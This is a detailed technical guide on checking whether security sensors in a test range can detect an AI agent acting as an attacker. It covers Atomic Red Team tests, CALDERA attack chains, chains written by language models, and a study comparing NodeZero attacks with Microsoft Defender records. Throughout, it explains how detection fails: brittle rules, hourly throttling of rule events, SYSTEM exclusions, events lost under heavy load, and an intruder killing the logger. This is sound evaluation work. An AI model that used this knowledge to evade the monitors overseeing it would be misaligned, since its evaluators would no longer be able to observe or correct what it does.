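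In the Sysmon column, the start of schtasks.exe comes from Red Canary's guide and the Registry entries come from Correia, who recommends Sysmon events 12 and 13 for monitoring the part of the Registry that holds scheduled tasks. Sysmon records these events only if its configuration covers that part. The network column depends on whether a test creates the task locally or remotely, because only remote creation requires a connection to another machine, as Strom and colleagues noted. Even then, the sensor may show only that the two machines communicated, not that one created a task on the other.

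Splunk has published recordings from its four scheduled-task tests in December 2020. They include event 4698 and a Sysmon log, so at least one of the tests must have created a task even though the runner reported an unclear result. The recordings don't separate the four tests, so they can't confirm each row of the table.

A range may also collect the task scheduler's own log. Unlike event 4698, it doesn't record the command a new task will run, but it does show whether the task ever ran. Microsoft examined both sources after finding malware that hides its scheduled tasks, and reports that both are off by default.

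Suppose the evaluator runs schtasks.exe on the file server. Sysmon records the new Registry entries, but event 4698 never appears in the SIEM. The evaluator can check the server's own Security log. If the event is there, the server isn't forwarding it. If it isn't, the audit setting is probably off.

The library's tenth test uses a tool called GhostTask to write the task directly into the Registry. According to the test's description, Windows won't log event 4698 when this happens, although Microsoft says the event occurs every time someone creates a task. A Security log that recorded all three tasks in the table would therefore miss this one.

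*Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap in Sysmon, found with an atomic test of how an intruder can use WMI to start a program automatically when a chosen event occurs. Sysmon has three event types for this technique, but under its default settings it recorded none of them. Its log still grew to about 108 megabytes during the testing, a rate of 2.5 to 3 gigabytes a day for each machine. An evaluator who checked only that Sysmon was sending data would have missed the gap.

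### Results that mislead

A test may not have run because the machine lacked a tool it needed. Donohue demonstrates this with a test that uses ProcDump, a Microsoft tool, to copy passwords from memory. The test fails on a machine without ProcDump. Invoke-AtomicRedTeam can check for missing tools and install them, but testers can also use it to run a test without its prerequisites.

The library's test for creating a task on another machine can fail in a less obvious way. Its default target is "localhost", the machine it is running on, and its user name and password are placeholders, so running it unchanged won't create a task on the file server. If a task called "spawn" still exists from an earlier run, schtasks.exe prompts for confirmation before replacing it, and with nobody there to answer, the test may hang until it times out. The usual limit is 120 seconds, according to the documentation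 of LimaCharlie, a security platform that offers Atomic Red Team as an add-on. In all these cases the cell stays "untested".

A security product can also block a test before it reaches the behaviour of interest. According to the GhostTask test's description, Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, may quarantine the tool. Any alert Defender raised would show only that it recognises the file. The evaluator would still not know whether any sensor could detect a task that an agent wrote into the Registry with its own tool. The evaluator should therefore record the block on the map and leave the Registry method as "untested".

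To get past this problem, Atomic Red Team's *Executing Atomic Tests* suggests that testers consider turning off blocking. This helps show what the sensors can record, but if the agent will face a range with blocking on, the evaluator also needs results from that configuration. The evaluator should keep the two sets of results separate, because a product may raise different alerts when blocking is off.

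Sometimes an alert comes from something other than the attack. The library contains hundreds of files that can set off antivirus software, as Donohue points out, so copying it onto a machine may cause an alert before any test has run. Cleanup commands can also cause alerts. Windows can log the deletion of a scheduled task as event 4699, described in Microsoft's *4699(S): A scheduled task was deleted*, and Correia recommends an alert for any task that someone creates, runs and deletes within a short time. A tester who cleans up immediately could trigger that alert and mistake it for evidence that the sensors had detected the task's creation. An agent that left its task in place would not trigger it. The evaluator should therefore clean up only after the search, or skip the cleanup commands and restore the snapshot.

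Detection rules can also match the public test too closely. Smith warned from the start that a rule matching regsvr32.exe only with the test's exact options will fail as soon as an intruder changes them slightly. Several scheduled-task tests have names such as "AtomicTask" and "ATOMIC-T1053.005". A rule that matched the word "atomic" would detect these tests every time but almost never detect a real intruder.

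frack113's Sigma rule *Powershell Create Scheduled Task* (2021) is a more realistic case. It cites the library's PowerShell and WMI tests and requires a log of the PowerShell code that runs on the machine. One part of the rule matches the names of PowerShell's scheduled-task commands, which anyone using them would normally have to type. The other part matches the WMI test, but only if five pieces of text all appear, including the option "-ClassName". PowerShell also accepts the shorter "-Class", so an agent could make the same WMI call without matching the rule. *Find sigma rule*, a lookup page that pairs atomic tests with Sigma rules, lists this as the only rule for the PowerShell test. An alert on either test therefore partly reflects that the author wrote the rule to match it.

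The evaluator can check how much an alert depends on the exact wording of a test by running a second version that does the same thing with different names, options and spacing. If only the original raises an alert, the map should show both results. Detection engineers call a rule that catches only the original "brittle", a term SpecterOps applies to rules based on superficial details that an attacker can easily change.

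The privileges a test runs with can distort its result in either direction. The file marks the WMI test as needing administrator rights. If the agent starts as an ordinary user and never gains those rights, an evaluator learns little from an alert on the WMI test about what the agent could do unnoticed. Too much privilege can also hide an action. Elastic's *Local Scheduled Task Creation* rule deliberately excludes programs running as SYSTEM, the most powerful Windows account, because Windows and its software use that account for routine work. Remote management tools often run commands as SYSTEM. An evaluator who started the schtasks.exe test through one of these tools could conclude that the rule was broken, even though it would have matched the same command from an ordinary user.

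### What tests leave behind

Leftovers from the tests can spoil the agent's run. The library's seventh test creates a task that starts PowerShell daily at 07:45 and runs a command stored in the Registry. If the task is still there when the agent starts work, any alert it causes could be mistaken for the agent's activity. The cleanup command for deleting the task discards its error messages, so a failed deletion can easily go unnoticed.

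Changes to the security settings are worse. Before running any tests on Windows, LimaCharlie's add-on tries to exclude the folder C:\AtomicRedTeam from Defender scans. Its cleanup step is supposed to remove the exclusion, but the documentation describes the cleanup as "best-effort". If the exclusion remained, an agent could keep its tools in that folder without Defender scanning them. The evaluator might then credit the agent with evading antivirus software that the evaluator's own tools had partly disabled. On Linux, the add-on installs PowerShell if it is missing, and the documented cleanup steps don't include removing it, so an agent on that machine would have a scripting language that the range's builders never meant to provide.

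An agent might also read a folder of scripts labelled with ATT&CK numbers, which would give it working examples of many attacks and show that someone has been testing the machine's defences. The graph-based mapping study points out that the tests are public and may be in the training data of AI models, so an agent could well recognise them.

Restoring the snapshots removes all of this from the machines in the range, so it is safer than relying on cleanup commands, but it doesn't affect records held elsewhere. A SIEM or a vendor's online console may keep the alerts from the tests, and some systems suppress repeated alerts for a while, so an alert from the last test could prevent an identical one during the agent's run. Evaluators can reduce the risk by clearing the old alerts, waiting for any suppression period to end and recording when the agent's run begins. They can also label the test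 alerts. Datadog, a monitoring company, tags alerts from its own atomic-testing tool as emulation so that nobody confuses them with real attacks, according to Beckstead.

After the final restoration, the evaluator should check that every sensor is still reporting. A sensor may fail to reconnect after a machine reverts to an earlier state, so a range that passed all its tests could have lost sensor coverage by the time the agent starts. A harmless event on each host, such as an ordinary login, is enough to check the connection without leaving attack traces for the agent to find.

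### Whether public tests are too easy

Passing these tests may be weak evidence that the sensors would detect a capable agent. The tests are public, security companies can tune their products to detect them, and an agent trying to avoid detection would probably not run such obvious commands. Denker largely agrees in *Detection validation*. He writes that passing an atomic test shows that a control works "at a basic level", but answers "maybe" to whether the same control would detect the technique under several layers of disguise. Smith also warned that passing the tests does not give complete assurance against a real adversary.

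Single-technique tests are useful as positive controls partly because they are easy. If the file server's sensors record nothing when someone creates a scheduled task with an unrenamed schtasks.exe, the evaluator has found a fault that would also hide many subtler actions. An agent's failure to trigger an alert on that server is then no evidence of stealth. Passing the tests doesn't show that the range could detect a skilled attacker, because a single public command can't establish that a rule is robust in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's sense.

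A successful test is weaker evidence than a failed one. If running schtasks.exe on the file server raises an alert, the evaluator knows that the sensor, the connection and at least one rule work for that command. If an agent later creates a task there without raising an alert, either it did something differently or the range has changed since the test. The saved telemetry may show which. The evaluator can't tell from the test alert how different the agent's method had to be. If the rule is brittle, a new command-line option could have been enough.

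## Multi-step emulation with CALDERA and similar platforms

Some detection rules raise an alert only after several events. For example, a rule might require a new scheduled task on a server, followed within ten minutes by a large upload from the same server. An atomic test produces only one of these events, so an evaluator who restores the snapshots between tests will never trigger the rule. Testing the rule requires a sequence of actions, which emulation platforms such as MITRE's CALDERA can run automatically.

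### How CALDERA works

CALDERA consists of a central server and plugins that add attack actions and other features, according to MITRE. The evaluator installs a small agent program on one or more machines in the range. The program contacts the server at intervals, collects a command, runs it and returns the output. It is separate from the AI agent that the evaluator will later measure.

MITRE's *Basic Usage* describes the other parts. An ability is a single action, such as compressing a folder. It has an ATT&CK number, a command for each operating system it supports and often a cleanup command. An adversary profile is an ordered list of abilities. Facts are pieces of information, such as a user name or a file path, that the evaluator supplies or CALDERA extracts from the output of earlier commands. CALDERA inserts them into later commands. If several facts fit the same place, it creates a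 version of the command for each.

A planner selects which abilities to run and when. The default planner runs the profile's abilities in order. The batch planner sends every command for which it has the necessary facts, waits for the results, and then checks whether they make more commands possible. When the run (an "operation" in CALDERA) ends, CALDERA executes the cleanup commands in reverse order unless the evaluator has told it to skip them.

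MITRE's *Operation Results* includes a sample operation run on a Mac with a profile called Thief. The profile's five abilities create a folder, search for files of certain types, copy them into the folder, compress it and upload the result to the CALDERA server. The operation started with three file types as facts, so the search and copy abilities each ran three times. In total, the five abilities produced nine commands, plus two for cleanup, and the run took just under eight minutes.

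### A chain across two machines

An evaluator could extend this profile to the workstation and file server from the earlier examples, using a test account and a planted document with no real information.

| Step | Runs on | Facts it needs | Fact it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the file server's address | Workstation | The server's name | The address |
| 2. Create a scheduled task on the file server that starts a second agent program | Workstation | The address and the test account's password | – |
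| 3. Find the planted document | File server | Part of its name | Its path |
| 4. Compress a copy | File server | The document's path | The archive's path |
| 5. Upload the archive to the CALDERA server | File server | The archive's path | – |

The evaluator should split this chain into two operations, because the default planner starts every new agent at the beginning of the profile. In a single operation, the agent on the file server would look up its own address and create another task. Putting that agent in a separate group, with a profile that contains only steps 3 to 5, prevents this.

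The chain can trigger the rule that detects a new task followed by an upload. It also tests whether the SIEM can connect events on different machines. The server's log might identify the workstation by name while the network sensor uses its address, and a rule that matches the two will fail if the SIEM has no record that they belong to the same machine. Atomic tests could pass on both machines without revealing this problem.

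The delay between steps can also affect detection. By default, CALDERA's agent programs wait two to eight seconds between abilities. An AI agent might take much longer, and if it waited an hour before uploading the document, a rule with a ten-minute limit would miss it. The evaluator can run the chain once at the default speed and once with pauses longer than the limit, then record both results.

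CALDERA's chains are also less realistic because the platform tends to run commands from its original agent program even after an earlier step has gained higher privileges, as Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025) point out in *Bounty Hunter*. A real intruder would usually continue from the new, more powerful session. This affects detection because many rules, like Splunk's rule for schtasks.exe, depend on which program started which. Bounty Hunter, their CALDERA plugin, starts a second agent with the higher privileges and continues from there.

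### Matching the record to the sensors

CALDERA's operation report gives each command's output, exit code, process number, ATT&CK technique and times. These details make it much easier for an evaluator to search several logs for a dozen actions, but some entries in the Thief record can mislead.

The report gives both the time a command ran and the time its result reached the server. For the first file search, these times are 54 seconds apart, so an evaluator who searched the logs around the later time could miss the event. One of the three copy commands failed because it couldn't find its file. The other two worked, so the compression and upload went ahead, and an evaluator who checked only that the upload succeeded would have missed the failure.

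Cleanup commands keep the name and technique number of the ability they undo. The command that deletes the archive therefore appears in the record as "Compress staged directory". If the deletion triggered an alert, the evaluator could easily credit the sensors with detecting compression. The report stores commands in encoded form, so the evaluator has to decode them to see the difference.

By default, a new agent program also clears the machine's command history when it first contacts the server. In the sample, this happened more than three hours before the operation began. Clearing the history could set off an alert unrelated to the chain, and it destroys a record that some ranges collect. The evaluator should turn this default off unless clearing the history is part of the test.

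*LMDG* (Mabrouk, Hatem and colleagues, 2025) automated the matching of log events to attack steps in a network of 25 virtual machines with simulated office work. The team used CALDERA to run 35 attacks that moved between machines. For each step, their software starts with the CALDERA agent's process ID and finds all its descendant processes. It then labels the Windows log events that contain any of these process IDs and fall within the step's time window. The team extended the window beyond CALDERA's finish time to catch delayed effects, and removed the agent's own control traffic.

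This is much more precise than treating everything that happened during an attack as malicious. But the software finds the processes in the Windows Security log, so it can't independently check whether that log works. It would also lose track of a program started by a scheduled task, because Windows' scheduling service starts that program rather than the agent.

### When a sensor detects CALDERA itself

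CALDERA's agent program, rather than the technique being tested, may trigger an alert during a chain. Holm and Helgeson, in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, summarise a 2024 study by Orbinato and colleagues in which all five antivirus products tested detected most of CALDERA's actions. More recently, Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues found that common antivirus software, including Windows Defender, still blocks the default agent program, and they turned Defender off for their main experiment.

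In newer measurements, Holm and Helgeson ran four automated attack tools in a range of 56 machines, with a SIEM and a network sensor but no antivirus. Over 283 six-hour tests, the tools triggered similar numbers of serious alerts, except that CALDERA triggered significantly more when it started with elevated privileges. The researchers counted alerts for each test as a whole, so the results don't show how many came from the agent program. CALDERA's extra alerts could have come from that program or from additional techniques that the higher privileges made possible.

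Test equipment can also fill the logs with its own activity. In *AI-based Attacker Models for Enhancing Multi-Stage Cyberattack Simulations in Smart Grids*, Sen, Pohl and colleagues (2024) recorded traffic in a laboratory model of a power network. In a run without any attack, 54 per cent of the packets were SSH, a remote login protocol, and they traced much of this to the computer they used to start the equipment by hand.

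To measure the effect of the agent program, an evaluator can leave it idle for as long as the chain would take, then run the chain, then run each of the chain's commands directly, without CALDERA. The table shows how to interpret the results for one command.

| Agent program idle | Command through CALDERA | Same command run directly | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Alert | No alert | The sensor detects the agent program |
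| No alert | Alert | No alert | The sensor reacts to how CALDERA starts the command |
| No alert | Alert | Alert | The sensor detects the command |
| Alert | Alert | Alert | The sensor probably detects both, and the alert details should show which is which |

In the first two cases, the technique should be marked "logged only" or "no record" in the coverage map, depending on the result of the direct run, and not "alerted". An alert on the idle agent program is still worth recording in its own row, since it shows that the sensor can detect at least one known remote-control tool on that machine.

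### Steps left untested after a block

Suppose the file server's EDR product stops the second agent program as soon as the scheduled task starts it. Steps 3 to 5 then never run, so the evaluator does not learn whether the sensors would detect someone compressing or uploading the document, and those cells stay "untested". An AI agent might reach the file server by another route and carry out the same steps without using any program that the EDR product recognises.

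Ordinary failures have the same effect. If each of five steps depended on the one before it, and had an 84 per cent chance of running once that step had run, the last would run only about 42 per cent of the time. CALDERA also stops giving new steps to an agent program that has been out of contact for too long (90 seconds in one of MITRE's example configurations), so a slow machine can look like a blocked one.

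CALDERA may also skip steps on purpose. Each ability has a visibility score, normally 50, and CALDERA skips any ability that scores above the operation's limit, normally 51. In MITRE's example, finding Symantec or McAfee antivirus on a machine adds three points to the score of an ability that captures network traffic, which takes it over the limit. Skipping such abilities would remove the actions that defenders are most likely to notice, which make the best positive controls, so evaluators should raise the limit before testing sensors.

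CALDERA can export its results as event logs or as an operation report. The event logs are easier to load into a SIEM, but they omit skipped steps. The operation report lists each skipped step and the reason it was skipped, so it is the better source for the coverage map.

To fill the gaps, the evaluator can run the remaining steps directly as single tests. The evaluator can also exempt the agent program in the EDR product, repeat the chain and keep those results separate. With this exemption, some products may also ignore commands that the agent starts. The evaluator can check for this by using the agent to run a command that is known to raise an alert.

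### How CALDERA compares with Atomic Red Team

Landauer, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Red Team Redemption*, compared nine open-source emulation tools and asked security professionals which features mattered to them. CALDERA came out best. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues report that an earlier survey of eleven tools reached similar conclusions, and they also consider CALDERA the most suitable platform for practical use. Both surveys assessed the tools mainly from their documentation and code, so they are a better guide to features than to performance.

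Atomic Red Team has tests for 14 of the 15 ATT&CK tactics but no planner. CALDERA has planners, but most of its actions assume that the intruder already controls a machine. Holm and Helgeson counted 2,157 actions available in CALDERA, of which 1,616 came from Atomic Red Team, so an evaluator can often run the same command with either. The main differences are in how each tool runs it.

| | Atomic Red Team | CALDERA |
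|---|---|---|
| Normal unit | One implementation of one technique | A sequence on one or more machines |
| Software on the target | A test runner, or none if the tester types the command | An agent program in regular contact with a server |
| Passing information between steps | The tester does it | CALDERA does it, using facts |
| Likely source of misleading alerts | The library's own files | The agent program and its traffic |
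| Effect of a block | One test fails | Later steps may not run |

The professionals whom Landauer and colleagues surveyed gave fairly low priority to whether security products disrupt an emulation tool. That is reasonable for a training exercise, where the organisers can turn the products off. But in a test of those products, a disruption can prevent the test from producing a result.

CALDERA is also a poor substitute for a skilled attacker when it chooses its own steps. In Holm and Helgeson's range it discovered 27 per cent of the machines and compromised 7 per cent, while Lore, a tool from their organisation, discovered all of them and compromised 97 per cent. This weakness matters less for coverage tests, because the evaluator can write the sequence of steps in advance.

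A fixed sequence is also easier to repeat. Bounty Hunter's planner gives the goal a reward of 1,000 and works backwards, multiplying the reward by 0.4 and adding 1 at each step. If the goal is to upload a folder, compressing the folder has a reward of 401 and finding it has a reward of about 161. The planner then runs the action with the highest reward among those it has enough information to run. It can also choose at random, favouring actions with higher rewards. In 1,000 runs with this setting, it produced 999 different sequences, which is useful for training defenders but not for a control.

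Fixing the random seed makes the planner's choices repeatable only if the range responds the same way each time. In one of the team's experiments, the planner switched to another method when a password search failed. A security product that blocked an action could cause the same kind of switch, so changing a sensor's settings could change which attacks the evaluator tested.

### Chains written by language models

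Writing a chain by hand takes time, and language models can now write much of it. In 2024, Sen and colleagues tried three small models that could run on a consumer graphics card, but none produced CALDERA code that worked without changes.

*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that does far better. The system gives a language model a report on a real attack and a description of the test network. The model extracts the attacker's aims, writes commands for each, assigns ATT&CK IDs and works out which steps depend on which. The system converts the result into CALDERA abilities and a profile, then runs the profile. If a command fails, the system classifies the error as bad syntax, an unmet dependency, a missing resource or a timeout, and asks the model for a corrected version, for up to three rounds.

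The team tested four models on 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency, running each combination five times. The test network had up to three Windows machines, with Defender turned off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best overall. Its chains averaged 27.3 steps, of which 70 per cent ran at the first attempt and 84 per cent after repairs. The chains included 52 per cent of the techniques in the original reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 88 per cent after repairs, but its chains were half as long. With Claude, writing and repairing a chain took just over three minutes and cost $0.35. All four models are now well behind the best available, so current models would probably do better.

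These chains are not repeatable enough to use as controls if the evaluator generates a new one each time. For nine of the 11 reports, the average number of steps over Claude's five runs isn't a whole number, so the five chains can't all have been the same length. Repairs can also change the implementation. In one published example, the system replaced a PowerShell command that listed the computers on a network. It used separate Windows programs instead, which a rule written for the PowerShell command would not match.

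A bigger problem is that the instructions allow the model to write a "simulation stub", such as a command that prints text, if it can't write a real one. The stub still carries an ATT&CK number, and it will almost always run without an error. The published success rates don't separate stubs from real attacks. If an evaluator mistook a stub for a real action and found no trace of the technique in the logs, the coverage map would wrongly show "no record" for a sensor that had nothing to detect.

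If the evaluator generates a chain once and saves it as two text files, they can read every command, replace the stubs, correct the technique numbers and confirm that each action has its intended effect. After that, with automatic repair turned off, the saved chain is as repeatable as one that a person wrote.

### Dividing the work

The evaluator should use single tests to fill in the coverage map, and chains to test only what depends on more than one event. The first step is to run each step of a planned chain directly. If a step leaves no record, a rule that depends on it can't work, and there is little point in running the chain until the logging is fixed. If all the steps leave records but the chain doesn't trigger the combined rule, the likely causes are the rule itself, its time limit or the way it matches machines.

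A step in a chain can fill its own cell only if the evaluator has confirmed that the action took effect and that any alert was not triggered by the agent program. The five-step chain above therefore requires five single tests, one run with the agent program idle, and two runs of the chain at different speeds, not counting repetitions.

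## Full attack runs compared with sensor records

The five-step chain uses two machines and could finish in minutes, but an AI agent's attack may last for hours and reach every machine in the range. Some monitoring faults appear only at that scale, because the sensors must handle far more events and because an EDR product may react to what has already happened. To find these faults, an evaluator can run a complete automated attack, save the attacker's log, and compare it with the sensor records.

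Prinos and Brush did this over nine days in May 2026, although their main aim was to build a framework for testing AI agents that choose security settings. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero, the automated penetration tester that carried out the attacks. Their employer benefits if security products look unreliable. However, most of the evidence comes from the security product's own records, and Microsoft's documentation explains several of the oddities they found.

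Their lab had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine, set up as a small company network with three separately administered parts. Microsoft Defender XDR, a suite that includes Microsoft's EDR product, monitored the network. The team ran four experiments, each starting with a baseline attack before any changes to Defender's settings. Two AI agents, one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other on a small security model from Cisco, then separately chose settings, and NodeZero attacked again after each change. NodeZero ran 20 attacks in all, each lasting one to two hours.

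### What the preflight checks covered

An experiment could take four hours, so the team wrote seven automatic checks to catch common problems before it started.

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Host reachability | The control software can connect to every machine |
| Defender status | The EDR product is enrolled and healthy on each machine, and the machine's risk score is acceptable |
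| Amazon login | The credentials for Amazon's cloud still work |
| Azure login | The control software can manage the lab's virtual machines |
| Disk space | The machine that runs NodeZero has room |
| Database address | The control software can find the database that holds NodeZero's log |
| Attack queue | No other attack is already running |

An unreachable machine or an expired login stops the experiment, while a high risk score or old alerts produce only a warning. The software can fix some problems itself, for example by restarting a machine.

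Only the Defender check concerns a sensor, and it shows that the product is running, not what it can detect. None of the seven checks carries out an attack action. A file server with the wrong audit settings would pass them all, so an evaluator would still need positive controls.

### Matching actions to records

After each attack, the control software collected NodeZero's log and Defender's records. It also copied some Windows event logs directly from the machines, because certain events in them don't reliably reach Advanced Hunting, Defender's search tool for raw data. It then labelled each NodeZero action with an ATT&CK technique and looked for Defender records from the same machine at about the same time, allowing for slow delivery and small clock differences.

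It is hard to choose how much time to allow between an action and its record, because a narrow window misses late records and a wide one picks up unrelated events. Over the 20 attacks, Prinos and Brush collected about 2,388 attacker actions and 207,000 Defender records, or 87 records per action. They call these records alerts, but many were probably ordinary telemetry. With so many records, an unrelated one can easily fall close in time to an action.

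In the study, Defender registered some detection for between 86 and 100 per cent of events in the first and last attacks of each trial. These overall rates are shares of events, not of attacker actions. The table for one baseline attack contains 3,479 events, more than all the actions NodeZero took in the study. An action that matched many records may have counted many times. A coverage map needs the share of attacker actions that demonstrably produced at least one record.

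An evaluator can estimate how many matches are coincidences by shifting every timestamp in the attacker's log by 20 minutes and repeating the comparison. If 60 per cent of the actions still match something, a match in the original comparison is weak evidence that the sensor recorded the action.

### Two rules and the processes that triggered them

Prinos and Brush looked closely at two of Defender's attack surface reduction (ASR) rules, which block specific kinds of risky behaviour. One protects LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins and keeps credentials in memory. The other blocks programs started through WMI or PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running commands on other machines.

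| | Credential-theft rule | Remote-execution rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant NodeZero actions | 370 | 66 |
| Times the rule fired | 55 | 47 |
| Ratio | 15% | 71% |
| Blocks logged within 60 seconds of a matching action | 0 | 0 |
| What mostly triggered it | Ordinary Windows processes | Processes that NodeZero had started |

The credential theft rule fired mostly on harmless activity while NodeZero was stealing credentials, so its ratio is not a detection rate. Of the 55 events, 38 came from svchost.exe, a standard process that runs Windows services, and four came from software that manages Azure virtual machines. The rest came from programs such as PowerShell and the command prompt, which an intruder might also use, so a few could have been NodeZero's. Elsewhere the study attributes 89 per cent of the events to svchost.exe, rather than the 69 per cent these counts give, and calls all of them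 benign.

It is also unclear how many of the 370 attempts could have triggered a rule. In one of the eight trials, the agent never turned on either rule, and the total may include that trial. In most trials, the agents also turned on LSA protection, a Windows setting that guards LSASS in a similar way. According to Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference*, the credential-theft rule adds nothing when LSA protection is on. Also according to the reference, administrators can generally ignore blocks on svchost.exe, and the rule by design doesn't report duplicate blocks. The low count therefore doesn't establish that the rule was faulty.

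The remote-execution rule did respond to the attacker. Nineteen of its 47 events involved the WMI process that NodeZero started for each command, and 12 involved command prompts. Some of the others involved programs that NodeZero had installed.

For a coverage map, a record should count towards an implementation only if the evaluator can trace it to the process that carried out the action. This requires the attacker's log to include process IDs. LMDG's method of following a CALDERA agent's descendant processes would also work for an AI agent if the software that runs its commands saves each command's process ID.

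The evaluator also has to know what kind of result a rule can produce. Microsoft lists both rules as generating no EDR alert, even when they block something, so the alert count for these rules would be zero no matter how many attacks they stopped. Unless another part of Defender raised an alert, the right entry would be "logged only", with "yes" in the column for blocking.

### How a working rule can look silent

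According to Microsoft's *Monitor attack surface reduction (ASR) rule activity*, Advanced Hunting limits ASR events to unique processes seen each hour and gives each event the time of its first occurrence within that hour. Defender therefore doesn't keep a separate searchable record of every ASR block.

A long-running process might trigger a rule at 10:02 while doing something harmless. If an intruder uses the same process for an attack at 10:40 and the rule blocks it, Advanced Hunting may show only the 10:02 event. An evaluator who searches from 10:39 to 10:41 would then find nothing and enter "no record", although the rule worked. Even if the intruder tried ten times before 11:00, there would still be only one event. The 71 per cent ratio for the remote-execution rule could therefore understate how often the rule intervened.

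In the study, the median time difference between attacker actions and ASR events was between 8 and 24 minutes. Throttling can explain a record with a time earlier than the action, because Defender keeps the first time in the hour, but it can't explain a later one. If the events mostly came after the actions, as the word "delays" suggests, many of the pairs were probably unrelated, which would fit the finding about svchost.exe.

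An evaluator using this part of Defender should search at least an hour either side of a test and test each rule only once per hour. Prinos and Brush interpret the limit as applying to each process ID, which suggests that starting a new process would also avoid it. Waiting is safer because Microsoft's wording is not entirely clear. The evaluator can also look for the event in the machine's own Windows event log. After the AI agent's run, the evaluator should likewise wait an hour before concluding that a rule produced no event.

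Ordinary telemetry is also limited. Microsoft says its EDR product restricts data collection to reduce noise and protect performance. An optional feature provides hourly summaries of events such as file creation, process starts and logins. A summary might show that one program started another 40 times, which helps to confirm that the activity occurred but doesn't identify which of the 40 starts belonged to the attacker. The summaries can take up to seven days to appear after the feature is turned on, so an evaluator who wants them has to turn it on in advance.

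### Blocks that only the attacker recorded

NodeZero's log records the outcome of each action and the type of any failure. In 15 cases, the target machine had fetched NodeZero's program but something prevented it from running. Prinos and Brush attribute these failures to the EDR product. For 13 of them, they found a named block in Defender's records from the same machine within five minutes, but they found none for the other two.

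They report this as 13 per cent of interventions missing from Defender's records, but two cases out of 15 are too few for a reliable rate. Even if the 15 were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent. Defender may also have recorded the missing blocks elsewhere, because the team searched only one table for two families of events, and Microsoft had introduced a separate table for automatic disruption events in July 2025. Some of the 13 matches may be coincidences, because a window of five minutes either side of an action is wide when a single attack can produce hundreds of blocks.

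The two cases are still a good reason to keep an attacker-side log. Without one, an evaluator searching Defender's records would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. When the attacker is an AI agent, the log should come from the software that runs its commands, not from the agent's own summary, which may be wrong. For each command, the log should include the machine, account, process ID, start and end times, and full output.

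Such a log also has gaps. If the agent leaves a script running in the background, the log will show the command that started it but perhaps nothing the script did later. The sensors' records can help fill these gaps, and they might also show that an unexplained failure in the attacker's log was a silent block. The log can in turn help explain the sensors' records, where an unexplained process might be the agent's script.

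### Events lost under heavy load

A sensor can also lose events when they arrive faster than it can record them. The best measurements of this come from Linux. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich ran programs that make a known number of system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start a program) and counted how many appeared in the logs.

In a test that imitates a busy mail server, the research tool CamFlow lost about 66 per cent of the events the researchers counted, and another research tool, ProvBPF, lost about 98 per cent. Sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool, recorded everything only after the researchers slowed the test programs to about a third of their normal speed. On a faster machine with up to 12 processor cores in use, Sysdig lost over 95 per cent of events in the worst case. It lost almost nothing while the machine compiled the Linux kernel, a task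 that uses a lot of processing power but makes relatively few system calls. The researchers' own logger, eAudit, lost no events in any test.

Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) later tested eAudit independently in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*. They generated 50,000 web connections, wrote 50,000 files and started a trivial program 50,000 times, and eAudit again lost nothing. Four other tools, which turn events into a graph of how files and processes affect one another, lost 90 to 100 per cent in most tests.

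The results for Linux's standard audit system are harder to reconcile. Sekar and colleagues found that it lost no events but slowed programs down by a factor of five to eight. *Ellipsis* (2022) tested it on a drone's flight controller, where it lost events whenever the control task ran more than 100 times a second, despite a buffer of 50,000 entries. SPADE, one of the graph-building tools that Houssel and colleagues tested, uses data from the same audit system and lost between 91 and 99 per cent of events. Configuration may explain the difference. When its queue fills up, the audit system can either discard events or make programs wait. Both are problems in a range, because discarding events leaves gaps in the record and waiting changes how fast the agent can work.

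These workloads are much heavier than an agent typing one command at a time, and none of the measurements covers a Windows EDR product. But an agent might guess thousands of passwords, search a large disk or unpack a big archive, and any of these can produce a burst of events. Sekar and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately create a heavy load to hide other activity.

An atomic test on an idle machine won't reveal this weakness. The evaluator can look for it by starting a harmless program 50,000 times on the file server and running the scheduled-task test at the same time. If the log contains only 45,000 of the program starts, the sensor lost 10 per cent of them. The evaluator can also check whether the record of the scheduled task survived. It is worth giving the results their own row in the coverage map, marked "under load", and repeating the test several times, since the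 task's record might survive a single run by luck.

Events can be lost even after a sensor has captured them. When Sekar and colleagues stopped a test program at a random moment, the standard audit system still had about 80,000 records in memory that it had not yet written to disk. An agent with full control of the machine could kill the logger and destroy these records. Sending logs to another machine wouldn't prevent this loss, because these records would not have been sent yet.

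### A product that changes during the evaluation

Defender's automatic responses varied more than anything else that Prinos and Brush measured. Defender can "contain" a user account that it considers compromised, which blocks the account from actions such as opening shared files on other machines. In the baseline attack on 18 May, they counted 111 containment events. In another baseline attack two days later, with the same lab and settings, they counted 991.

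The researchers had tried to prevent this kind of drift by turning off Defender's cloud-delivered protection, because Microsoft updates its detection intelligence independently of the customer's settings. They left automatic investigation and response at its default level, full automation. This is a realistic choice, but the logic behind the feature's decisions is not public.

Leftover alerts from earlier attacks are one likely cause of the increase. They had accumulated in Defender and raised the machines' risk scores, which made Defender more likely to intervene in the next attack. In early trials, it isolated machines and contained accounts so aggressively that several attacks in a row produced almost no data. Partway through the study, the team began to close old alerts, release isolated machines and reset the risk scores between attacks. The next two baseline attacks produced only 2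 and 71 containment events.

The cleanup didn't make the count stable. In one later trial, it rose from 71 in the baseline attack to 924 in the next attack, although the agent had only set LSA protection to "disable", its default state. NodeZero doesn't follow exactly the same path each time, which could account for part of the difference. The event names also suggest that Defender records each blocked attempt separately, in which case a single decision to contain an account could produce hundreds of events if the attacker kept trying.

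Microsoft was changing the product around the same time. Its list of new features for May 2026 includes the automatic isolation of compromised devices. In an announcement last updated on 9 June, Microsoft said it would automatically switch on new monitoring and disruption of remote procedure calls, which let one machine run functions on another. During the study, Prinos and Brush began to see containment events for remote procedure calls that had not appeared in their earlier data. The new feature may be the reason, but nobody has confirmed it.

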